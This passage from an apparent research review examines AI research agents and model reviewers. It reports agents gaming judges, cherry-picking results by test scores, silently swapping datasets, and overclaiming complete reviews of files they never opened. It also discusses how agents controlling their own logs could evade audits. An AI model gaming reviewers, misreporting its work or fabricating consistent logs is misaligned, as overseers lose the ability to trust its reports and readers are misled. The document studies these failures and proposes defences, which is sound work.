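However, training a model on a judge's verdicts can make its answers more convincing without making them more correct. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained Qwen3 models on school maths problems and rewarded answers that a model judge accepted without seeing the correct solution. The share of answers the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the share of correct answers stayed at 20%. A strict panel of other judges from three model families accepted 55% of the wrong answers.

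This is the closest evidence that a judge's reward can cause misleading work, because Zhou trained the models and measured the result. The experiment still differs from paper review in that maths answers are right or wrong, the models' reasoning was suppressed, and none of the answers was a null result.

### Research systems that choose by test results

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined how two research systems select which of their own experiments to pursue or report. The systems were Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, the successor to Lu and colleagues' system. Both use a built-in reward function to compare experiments.

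Machine-learning researchers normally train a method on one part of the data, compare versions on a second part, and use a third part, the test set, only for the final measurement. Choosing the version that happens to do best on the test set is much like trying many analyses and reporting only the significant one.

Luo and colleagues had the systems work on an invented puzzle about strings of coloured shapes, which the underlying models could not have seen. From each of 20 projects, they took five experiments that ranked in the same order on training, validation and test results. They then reversed only the test results, so the experiment with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. The table shows how often, in 200 trials per condition, each system chose the experiments that ranked best and worst on training and validation.

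| System | Best chosen, original results | Best chosen, test results reversed | Worst chosen, original results | Worst chosen, test results reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory | 78.5% | 43.5% | 1% | 10% |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 82% | 31.5% | 0% | 49% |

Since only the test results changed, they must have caused the shift. This is close to a matched-pair experiment on a preference for favourable results, and the effect on The AI Scientist v2 was very large. However, the reward functions were used to choose between experiments, not to review finished papers. A better test result is also a legitimate reason to favour a method if nobody has used the test set before; the problem is using it repeatedly to choose what to report.

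Luo and colleagues did not find every kind of cheating they looked for. Neither system trained on the test data, and neither seemed to choose the more flattering of two measures of accuracy. When the instructions listed one measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only that one in all 20 runs, whether it made the results look better or worse. But The AI Scientist v2 chose easy datasets more often when it could see earlier methods' scores on them (47.1% of its choices, compared with 18.0% when it could not).

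Both systems also sometimes replaced the dataset or used only part of it without saying so in the paper. In three runs, The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% accuracy on a task where deliberate errors in the labels should have limited accuracy to 70% or 80%. Luo and colleagues suspect that the systems' internal feedback favours quick solutions with high scores, but they did not test this by changing the feedback.

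A reviewer who saw only the paper would have had trouble spotting any of this. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had only the paper, it flagged 32% of the projects that had selected their results after the fact and 25% of those that had not. When it also had the code and the logs of every run, it flagged 67% and 27%, respectively. Such logs are often unavailable. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) found that 83% of 24 research systems had released their code, but only 38% had released the random seeds or execution records needed to reproduce a run.

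### Significant findings in data without an effect

Agents can report too many positive results even when no reviewer is involved. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Research Agents as Tests of Return Predictability*, Liu (2026) gave four agents 700 months of simulated investment returns and eight possible predictors. Each agent built a forecasting model and said whether it would beat the average of past returns. In 110 datasets nothing predicted the returns, and in another 80 one predictor explained 1% of their variation. The table shows how often each agent said its model would beat the average, and how often a conventional test, corrected for the number of predictors, found a relationship.

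| | No real predictor | One real predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34% | 74% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 16% | 57% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 44% | 84% |
| Qwen3-32B | 35% | 44% |
| Conventional test | 8% | 56% |

At least one predictor looked significant before correction in 51% of the main design's 80 null datasets. Testing eight independent predictors at the 0.05 level would be expected to produce this in 34% of datasets (1 − 0.95⁸), but the simulated data happened to contain unusually many misleading predictors. The agents reported success in 16% to 42% of the 80 datasets. Most of their rates were close to 34% or higher, but all were below 51%, so the agents were more careful than a researcher who believed every significant result, though less careful than the conventional test.

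Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Terra detected more real predictors than the test did, but mostly because they accepted weaker evidence. When Liu allowed the test the same rate of false positives, none of the three commercial agents had a clear advantage, and Qwen3-32B did worse than the test.

The agents had not broken any rule, since the instructions set no standard of evidence. Liu then told the three commercial agents to report success only if they would reject the hypothesis of no predictability at the 5% level, after accounting for every model they had tried. Their false positive rates fell to between 0% and 3%. Their detection rates also fell, from 74% to 45% for Opus 5.5, from 59% to 6% for Sol and from 71% to 15% for Terra. The earlier figures for Sol and Terra come from fresh runs without the rule.

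Asking agents for an impressive result makes false positives much more common. In *Inference After Coding Agents*, Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every effect was zero and asked for "one compelling, defensible finding". The agents reported a significant result 54% to 98% of the time, with Claude Opus 5.5 lowest at 54% and GPT-6.1 Sol at 88%. An agent that ran independent analyses and reported the best one would need about 15 analyses to reach 54% and about 76 to reach 98%.

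The team also reran the agents on different parts of the same data to measure how strongly their choice of analysis depended on the results. On data from a well-known study of the minimum wage, GPT-6.1 Sol was nearly twice as likely to report its chosen analysis when that analysis looked favourable, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 chose the same analysis every time. On data about immigration and support for welfare, GPT-6 Luna explicitly tried to restrain its own search, but was still 2.42 times as likely to choose its analysis again when the result was significant. An agent's written account of its own restraint is therefore weak evidence that it was restrained.

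Users can apply similar pressure. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps with A/B tests, in which a company compares two versions of a product. In several sessions, the agent suggested ways to make a disappointing result significant, such as leaving out data from unfavourable days.

Agents may also give one favourable analysis too much weight. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* includes two cases in which an agent reported that several models showed no relationship, found one analysis that did, and answered yes to the research question.

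A stated belief can also change an agent's conclusion. In another part of the study, Liu added one sentence telling agents either that earlier research had found a real signal or that success was very unlikely. Opus 5.5 reported success in 61% of datasets with the optimistic sentence and 32% with the sceptical one. Terra did so in 87% and 34%. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026), two agents' estimates barely changed when they were prompted to find support for a hypothesis. The share of estimates that significantly supported the hypothesis rose from 18.7% to 26.0% for one agent and from 23.4% to 24.7% for the other, with overlapping confidence intervals. For one agent, the request affected only the final verdict.

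If rewarding agents with a reviewer's score worked the same way, the first sign might be a more optimistic abstract with no change in the paper's tables. A reviewer could catch this by comparing the abstract with the tables, but many model reviewers are poor at this.

### Reports of unfinished work

Agents also misreport what they have done. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as mathematical proofs or the code of a payment service. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. All the files fitted in the models' working memory, and the prompts asked the agents to report the scope of their review.

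In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened, even though seeing a single distinctive line counted as opening a file. In 80.4% of these incomplete runs, or about 55% of all runs, the final report misleadingly claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had opened every file.

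No reviewer's score was at stake here, and claiming to have read a file differs from claiming an effect that the data do not support. But the results matter for reviewer reward because they show how little a final report may reveal about the work behind it. A reward based only on the report would be the same whether a claim of thoroughness was true or false.

*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026) describes similar behaviour in four real attempts at autonomous research. The agents consistently reported success despite clear failures and exaggerated the importance of their work. The paper suggests that the cause is ordinary chatbot training, which rewards models for being agreeable and helpful. This is a conjecture, but if it is correct, agents could be biased towards good news before any reviewer scores their papers.

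### Agents that dropped marketable claims

The case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) point the other way. The team took the main questions from two unpublished NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the inputs to a model for tabular data no longer resemble the data it was built to handle. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for model use and a separate computing budget.

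A copy of the model reviewed each draft as a NeurIPS referee would, and the agents could also use three outside reviewing tools. The goal was a paper good enough for a leading conference. The agents therefore had a strong reason to make their results look better, especially because their own reviewer never recommended acceptance.

Before seeing the outcome, Kirgis and colleagues asked their coauthors what they expected. Seven of the 11 who answered predicted that the agent would p-hack or cherry-pick results, and four of 11 predicted that it would misreport whether an experiment had succeeded. But when the team read the logs and code, it found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments to tell a better story. The agents started with more marketable claims and dropped them in favour of negative results.

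The persona agent dropped its planned headline finding after an early test produced a null result. It later compared its method with a rival method, using the same training budget for both, and the result overturned the paper's new headline claim. Near the end, it tested another method for nine hours and recorded that it failed.

The other agent abandoned each of its early ideas as the experiments failed, and began a paper reporting a negative result. A later test on a second model seemed to reverse that result, which would have given the agent something positive to report, but the agent checked the statistics and found an error. Assistant agents made up or distorted results five times across both runs, and the main agent caught every case before the final draft.

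Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software. That agent also wrote down its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative finding.

This is direct evidence of how agents respond to AI reviewers while doing real research. It counts against the idea that agents will always chase a positive result when a reviewer keeps rejecting their work. Its main weakness is the small sample of three full runs on two questions. The reviews also served only as feedback within a run and were not used to train the agents, so the experiment cannot show how thousands of rounds of reward would change their behaviour.

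The negative papers were also flawed. Both agents tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and rejected them too quickly. After a few detectors had failed, the second agent argued that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the researchers who posed the question, called this "a huge leap". David Africa, who graded the persona paper, thought its results came from choices made after the fact. The researchers scored the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6.

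The agents may also have had little choice. They had to produce a paper, so an agent with no successful method could only report a failure or invent a success. Some of the coauthors argued that settling early on a negative result was similar to gaming the task. Kirgis and colleagues reserve "gaming" for papers that win a high score with an attractive but unsupported result, which these papers did not do.

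Differences in the instructions may explain part of the contrast with the simulated datasets. Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding, and Liu asked for a forecast that would beat a benchmark. Kirgis and colleagues instead gave their agents an open question and days to check the answer. The studies also used different models and tasks, so nobody can yet tell which difference mattered.

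### Research and review adapting to each other

Reviewer scores could also change research without being used to train any agent, if people and agents copy whatever gets accepted. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) models this as a game. Authors choose between work designed for acceptance and riskier exploratory work, and reviewers choose between reading carefully and judging quickly from surface signs of merit. Authors and reviewers can be people or machines.

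Let x be the share of authors who aim for acceptance and y the share of reviews that rely on surface signs. The advantage of each shortcut over the more careful choice is

authors' advantage = α + βy

reviewers' advantage = γ + κx

The model has two stable outcomes when α and γ are negative and β and κ are large enough to outweigh them. For example, if α is −0.2, β is 0.5, γ is −0.3 and κ is 0.5, authors do better by aiming for acceptance once more than 40% of reviews are superficial. Reviewers do better by reviewing superficially once more than 60% of authors aim for acceptance, because those authors produce more papers to review. Careful reviewing and exploratory research reinforce each other when both shares are below these thresholds, while superficial reviewing and aiming for acceptance reinforce each other when both are above.

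A community can therefore get stuck with superficial reviews even if everyone would prefer exploratory work and careful reviewing. Reviewers won't reward an author who is the only one to switch to exploratory work, and a reviewer who starts reading carefully will still have a large number of papers to review.

The model does not include a preference for positive results, but such a preference could raise β if superficial reviewers favour positive results more than careful reviewers do, and authors who aim for acceptance produce more of them. If β rose from 0.5 to 0.8, the share of superficial reviews at which aiming for acceptance becomes worthwhile would fall from 40% to 25%.

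These numbers are invented, and Liu and colleagues also use illustrative inputs instead of estimates from a real conference. They present the model as a warning about a possible mechanism, not a forecast. They assume the signs and sizes of the payoffs, which a study of real authors and reviewers would have to establish.

### Testing whether the reward is to blame

To test whether rewarding agents with a reviewer's score causes false positives, researchers would have to vary only the reward. They could train two copies of a research agent on the same questions, using real experiments or data rather than invented results. The same model reviewer would set both rewards, reading the whole paper for one copy and only the question and method for the other. Both copies would then analyse new datasets with no true effect, and the researchers would compare how many analyses each copy ran and how often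 it reported a finding.

The second copy matters because any reward for papers might make an agent more persuasive or more thorough. A third copy, with a known bonus for positive results, would show how strongly the agent responds to a preference of a given size.

If one copy reported false findings in 34% of the new datasets and the other in 44%, the researchers would need about 370 datasets per copy for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would also have to repeat the training several times, because copies trained with the same reward can behave differently by chance. They could tell from the logs whether a copy with more positive findings had tried more analyses, invented its results or only described them more optimistically.

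## What reduces the preference?

Nobody has tested a remedy against a positive-result preference in model reviewers, because nobody has yet measured that preference with matched papers. The experiments below tested remedies for related faults, such as approving weak designs or rewarding confident prose. Hiding the results and averaging over two versions of a paper should in principle each remove the preference if done well. The other remedies might weaken it or limit its harm.

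### Scoring the method before the results

In results-hidden review, the model first scores the question and the method from a version of the paper without results, so the results cannot influence those scores. It then reads the whole paper and checks only whether the results support the conclusions. Registered reports in psychology work in much the same way with human referees.

In *SoundnessBench*, Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested the first step. They took 1,099 ICLR submissions from 2022 to 2026 and had Gemini 2.5 Pro extract each paper's hypothesis and planned experiments, but not its results. Human referees had rated the soundness of 641 of these papers high and 458 low. Twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, then judged whether each plan was sound.

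With an ordinary prompt, the models approved on average 91.8% of the sound plans, but also 74.0% of the weak ones. With a stricter prompt, which told them to call a plan weak unless it was clearly strong, they approved only 19.9% of the weak plans, but also only 36.2% of the sound ones. If half of all plans were sound, 55% of those approved under the ordinary prompt would be sound, compared with 65% under the strict one. The strict prompt worked much better with some models than others. Under it, Claude Opus 4.6 approved 66.4% of the sound plans and 27.8% of the weak ones, while GPT-5.4 approved no plans.

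The referees had seen the results when they scored soundness, so their scores may reflect a preference for positive results. Ho and colleagues therefore asked 12 machine-learning researchers to judge 327 of the plans without results. Under the ordinary prompt, the models still approved 64.8% of the plans these researchers judged weak. The models did detect gross flaws. When the team gave 100 sound plans experiments that did not fit the plans' hypotheses, GPT-5.4's approval rate fell from 77% to 1%. The models saw no results in any test condition, so the experiment can't show whether hiding results improves or worsens a model's judgement of the method.

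Hiding the results also leaves room for an agreement preference, because the model can still score a plan higher when it rates the hypothesis as likely to be true. The plan of a finished paper may also hint at the results, since authors tend to drop experiments that didn't produce useful findings. Scoring the plan before anyone runs the experiments prevents these hints but doesn't remove the agreement preference.

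A preference for positive results could return in the second step if the reviewer checks positive conclusions less carefully, as Emerson's orthopaedic referees seem to have done. Suppose an unsupported conclusion loses a paper two points when the reviewer catches it, and the reviewer catches 60% of them in null papers but 40% in positive ones. Flawed positive papers would then score 0.4 points higher on average than equally flawed null papers. This is still better than giving every positive paper a bonus, because the scores of sound papers wouldn't be affected.

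ProReviewer is a natural candidate for this second step because it marks each claim in its log as supported, weak or invalid. Fang and colleagues found that the log entries cited in its reviews supported 98.3% of the reviews' points, but about one in eight of those entries misrepresented the paper. ProReviewer also missed almost three-quarters of the planted errors described earlier. Its training reward includes closeness to human scores, so anyone using it here should use its checks of individual claims and ignore its overall score.

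The main drawback of hiding results is that some results matter more than others. A plan to test a cheap drug against a common cancer gets the same score whether or not the drug works, though a cure would matter far more to readers. The drawback is greater in machine learning, because a new method's performance is often the main reason to read about it. A conference could add a separate score for importance, given after the reviewer has seen the results. If the reviewer's preference shifts that score by 0.4 points and the score counts for a quarter of the total, the preference shifts the total by 0.1 points.

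### Averaging a positive and a null version

Another approach is to have a model rewrite the paper as if the main result had come out the other way. The reviewer scores both versions in separate sessions, and the paper receives the average. The table shows three papers scored by a reviewer that adds 0.4 points for a positive result.

| Paper | Real result | Ordinary score | Positive version | Null version | Average |
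|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Positive | 6.4 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| B, as good as A | Null | 6.0 | 6.4 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| C, slightly better | Null | 6.2 | 6.6 | 6.2 | 6.4 |

Ordinary review ranks A first. Averaging the scores of each paper's two versions ranks C first and ties A and B, because each paper gets half the bonus whatever its real result. The bonus can differ between papers, but as long as both versions are credible, a given study's average is the same whichever result is real. The method therefore also cancels a preference for the outcome that matches the reviewer's beliefs.

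Writing a credible second version is the hard part. A paper with a positive result often includes later experiments on why the method works, which make no sense if it doesn't. A paper with a null result may spend pages ruling out reasons the study could have missed a real effect. The editing model has to replace this material as well as the numbers.

If editing makes a paper worse, the bonus may not cancel completely. Let e₁ be the points lost when a model turns a positive paper into a null one, and e₂ the points lost in the other direction. Positive papers then keep an advantage of

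(e₂ − e₁) / 2

If e₁ is 0.1 and e₂ is 0.5, that is 0.2 points, half the original bonus. If e₁ is the larger loss, null papers have the advantage instead.

Even much simpler rewriting goes wrong fairly often. In *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek-V3 rewrote research ideas in different styles and was meant to keep their content. The ideas had no results, so the model did not have to change any findings. Human checkers looked at 40 pairs for each style and judged that the model had preserved the scientific substance in 97.5% of plain paraphrases but only 87.5% of the most heavily promotional versions.

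Averaging doubles the number of reviews, adds the work of rewriting, and, like hiding the results, removes the credit a paper would get for a surprising result. It would take less work to estimate the average bonus once from a few hundred matched pairs and subtract it from every positive paper's score. But this would overcorrect some papers and undercorrect others if the bonus varies by field or topic.

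### Changing the guidelines

Changing the reviewer's instructions takes almost no effort. In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three open models score 1,500 ICLR 2024 papers with different guidelines. They measured how far the models' scores typically were from the average human score, giving large errors extra weight.

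The official NeurIPS guidelines worked best for all three models. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the typical error was 3.06 points without guidelines, 2.07 with NeurIPS's, 2.91 with ICLR's and 3.18 with those from ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles reviewing for language-processing conferences. The wording mattered as much as the source. When ChatGPT rewrote the NeurIPS guidelines as short instructions, the same model's error rose to 3.08.

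The team also had Gemini 2.5 Pro derive guidelines from human reviews. These generally did worse than the official guidelines, and turning them into a checklist with a point for each item lowered performance further. For Qwen3-32B, guidelines based on the best reviews gave an error of 3.48 without the checklist scoring and 4.57 with it.

The ARR guidelines are the most relevant here because they warn referees not to dismiss a result for being unsurprising or for contradicting their beliefs. They produced the largest errors of the three official texts. ChatGPT's shortened version left out the warning, and the error fell for all three models, but so much else changed that removing the warning may not have contributed.

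Li and colleagues' measure can't show whether any of the guidelines reduce a preference for positive or agreeable results, so these findings don't show that the warning failed. If human referees prefer results they agree with, a guideline that removed the same preference from a model would move its scores away from theirs and increase the error. Most of the error also probably comes from scores that are too high overall. Judging by the spread of human scores in Fichtl and colleagues' ICLR sample, a reviewer that gave every paper the average human score would probably have an error below two points.

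Experiments on related faults suggest that prompting may not help much. Statistical guidance did not stop models from treating p-values on either side of 0.05 as opposites, and a strict prompt did not make reviewers less sensitive to rhetoric. Macharla Vasu and colleagues tried several reviewing prompts in preliminary tests, and every effect of writing style kept its direction and statistical significance. An instruction not to penalise null results is still worth testing with matched pairs, because it would be easy to use.

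### Training a reviewer to find sound objections

Many trained reviewer models learn to imitate human reviews and scores, so they may pick up the referees' preferences. In *PaperCritic*, Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026) instead trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to list serious objections to a paper. They call an objection sound if its premises are correct, and substantive if it raises at least a moderate concern that a main claim or its central evidence may not hold.

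The dataset contains 23,215 objections to 989 ICLR papers from 2020 to 2023. Human referees wrote 62% of them and GPT-5.2 wrote the rest. GPT-5.4 graded the objections, and on a sample of 226 it agreed with three human experts about as well as they agreed with each other. It judged only 27% of all the objections both sound and substantive, including about 52% of GPT-5.2's and 12% of the human ones. GPT-5.4 is closely related to GPT-5.2, so some of the gap may reflect a shared style or shared blind spots.

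Ryu and colleagues first trained the model to imitate the good objections, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of the model's objections that are sound and substantive, and recall is the share of the known good objections that it finds. Suppose there are six known good objections to a paper. A review that makes eight objections, four of them good, and finds three of the six scores 0.5. A review that makes one safe objection, which is among the six, scores only 0.29 despite its perfect precision. The table shows average results on 100 test papers, in percent.

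| Reviewer | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaperCritic | 47.4 | 51.4 | 45.1 |
| PaperCritic trained without the recall reward | 65.0 | 10.3 | 13.2 |
| PaperCritic trained without the soundness grader | 13.1 | 53.0 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.0 | 55.2 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 29.3 | 73.8 | 39.1 |

PaperCritic did better than much larger models because it made fewer bad objections, though Claude Opus 5 found far more of the known problems. Its lead over DeepSeek could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from −0.8 to 12.6 points. GPT-5.4 graded these results too, but PaperCritic also came first when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded them. Five of seven human experts preferred PaperCritic's review to DeepSeek's.

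Training also narrowed the model's style. The phrase "can you" appeared in none of its objections before reinforcement learning and in 72% afterwards. Objections with the phrase were graded as sound 15.5 percentage points more often than those without it. A request for evidence contains few factual claims that a grader could find false, so the model may partly have learned to phrase objections safely. Ryu and colleagues do not determine the cause.

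Human scores play no part in PaperCritic's reward, so the model can't learn a preference by imitating them. But PaperCritic produces no score, so somebody would have to turn its objections into one. Counting them would not work, because it raises about nine on every paper. Weighting them by severity could bring the preference back if the model or person assigning the weights is harder on null papers. PaperCritic might also find more fault with an identical method when the result is null. Researchers could test this by giving it pairs of papers that differ only in their results and comparing what it objects to in each methods section.

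PaperCritic also does not consider novelty, clarity or the outside literature, so an editor would need another way to judge them. Better training data may not remove an agreement preference. Zahraei and colleagues found that safety datasets redistributed the bias in their models without eliminating it.

### Correcting for style

A reviewer that ignored style would no longer mark down papers with null results for cautious prose. Ji and colleagues built a tool to reduce the influence of style, though they tested it on research ideas, not papers. A small trained model writes the judge a note describing an idea's style, how far it departs from neutral writing, and how to avoid being swayed by it. For a wordy idea, the note might include an instruction not to reward elaboration.

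The tests used 600 ideas from NeurIPS and ICLR papers, each in 15 versions. Some versions changed only the style, while others added or removed substance or introduced a logical flaw. The table gives averages for four general-purpose judges: two Qwen3.5 models, Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Method | Score change due to style | Stronger version scores higher | Plain strong version beats hyped weak one |
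|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.57 | 50% | 55% |
| Prompt to consider style | 0.58 | 55% | 57% |
| Notes from a large general model | 1.00 | 56% | 85% |
| Notes from the trained model | 0.50 | 76% | 90% |

The trained model's notes made judges much better at recognising substance but reduced their sensitivity to style by only about 11%. Simply asking judges to consider style barely helped on average, and it worsened all three measures for Qwen3.5-4B. Notes from a large general model nearly doubled judges' sensitivity to style, apparently because the judges overcorrected.

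Low sensitivity to style can also mean that a reviewer no longer distinguishes stronger ideas from weaker ones. When OpenReviewer had background literature from an idea's field, style changed its scores by only 0.08 points, but it never scored the stronger version of an idea higher. Anyone testing a remedy for a positive-result preference should check for the same failure, because a reviewer that gives every paper the same score also shows no preference.

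Style correction can reduce *f*, the points that assertive wording adds, but it doesn't change *c*, the preference for positive results. If *f* fell by 11% from 0.54 points, the gap between a fully assertive positive paper and a fully cautious null one would shrink by 0.06 points. Overcorrection is a risk here too, since a reviewer told to distrust confident language might mark down a null paper that firmly and correctly rules out a large effect.

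### Reading the logs and code

Access to logs and code makes unsupported positive results easier to catch, though it does not stop a reviewer from preferring positive results. Luo and colleagues' detector of methodological faults was right 74.0% of the time with the logs and code and 51.4% of the time with the paper alone. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a scientist who assessed reviews of Nature-family papers credited a Gemini 3.0 reviewer with finding a computational bias in the code that nobody could have found from the manuscript.

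False alarms reduce the benefit, because honest authors lose points too. If the reviewer also wrongly flags a share h of honest papers, the earlier condition for overclaiming to pay, c > d × P, becomes

c > (d − h) × P

When a detector has a paper's logs and code as well as the paper itself, reviewers' preference must be stronger for cherry-picking to be worthwhile. With a one-point penalty and the rates given earlier for Luo and colleagues' detector, the minimum preference rises from 0.07 points with the paper alone to 0.40 points with the logs and code added.

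*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) separated what a program can check from what needs a model. Dong turned 74 correct scientific programs into small research reports with results files and logs, and planted one fault in a copy of each. The report, results file and log were inconsistent in 49 copies, and all three contained the same wrong number in the other 25.

A program that traced every reported number to its source caught all 49 disagreements and none of the 25 consistent fabrications. GPT-5.6 Terra flagged 23 of the 25, usually by working out the answer from the code. In one case, it calculated a value of 1 where the report gave 1,000. It also flagged 12 of the 74 reports without planted faults. Eight of those flags were correct, because Dong had made real mistakes in preparing the reports, and four were wrong.

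These reports were small enough for the model to do the calculations itself. In a separate test on tables of 120 rows, it missed every case in which Dong had duplicated rows or shuffled the values to be predicted. False alarms also depended on how Dong described the task. The model flagged 68.7% of correct programs at least once in eight readings when the prompt described a whole research problem, and 36.0% when the prompt described only the step the program was meant to perform. With the narrower prompt, the model also caught fewer of the defective programs (72.8%, compared with 87.7%).

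### Agents trained against the corrected score

A correction that works on ordinary papers may fail once an agent trains against the corrected reviewer, because the agent will learn to exploit the reviewer's remaining faults. No one has tested any of these corrections against such an agent.

Hiding the results should be the hardest fix for an agent to game, if the reviewer scores the plan before the agent runs anything. Later results can't change that score, so the agent can't raise it by trying 20 analyses or inventing an effect. The agent could still learn to write plans that sound rigorous, which is a serious problem because models approve 74% of weak plans. It could also learn to make unsupported conclusions pass the second check.

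Paired averaging removes the reward for a positive result only if the second version stays credible. The agent writes the text that the editing model changes, so it could learn to write positive papers that lose little when edited. If training standardises rewards within a group, even a small remaining advantage can have a large effect.

If an agent's reward doesn't depend on its results, the agent also has no incentive to look for a method that works. Its developers could add a separate reward for performance on test data the agent never sees, and have a program, not a reviewer, measure that performance.

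The remedies that rely on a model's judgement look weaker. An agent could still exploit any preference that new guidelines fail to remove. The style corrector learned from a fixed set of variants, so an agent could find persuasive wording outside that set. PaperCritic's graders are also models, and an agent might learn to avoid PaperCritic's usual objections without doing better research, as Zhou's models learned to convince a judge without solving more problems.

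Logs help only if the agent can't write them. An agent that controls the log, the results file and the report can make all three agree, and Dong's tracing program would pass them. The computing system should therefore record every run, and a separate program should rerun the code. Rerunning exposes an invented number but not a real one picked from 20 analyses. To correct for that selection, the reviewer needs the complete list of runs so it can require stronger evidence when there are more. With 20 independent analyses, lowering the threshold for each from 0.05 to 0.05 / 20 = 0.0025 reduces the chance of at least one false positive from 64% to about 5%.
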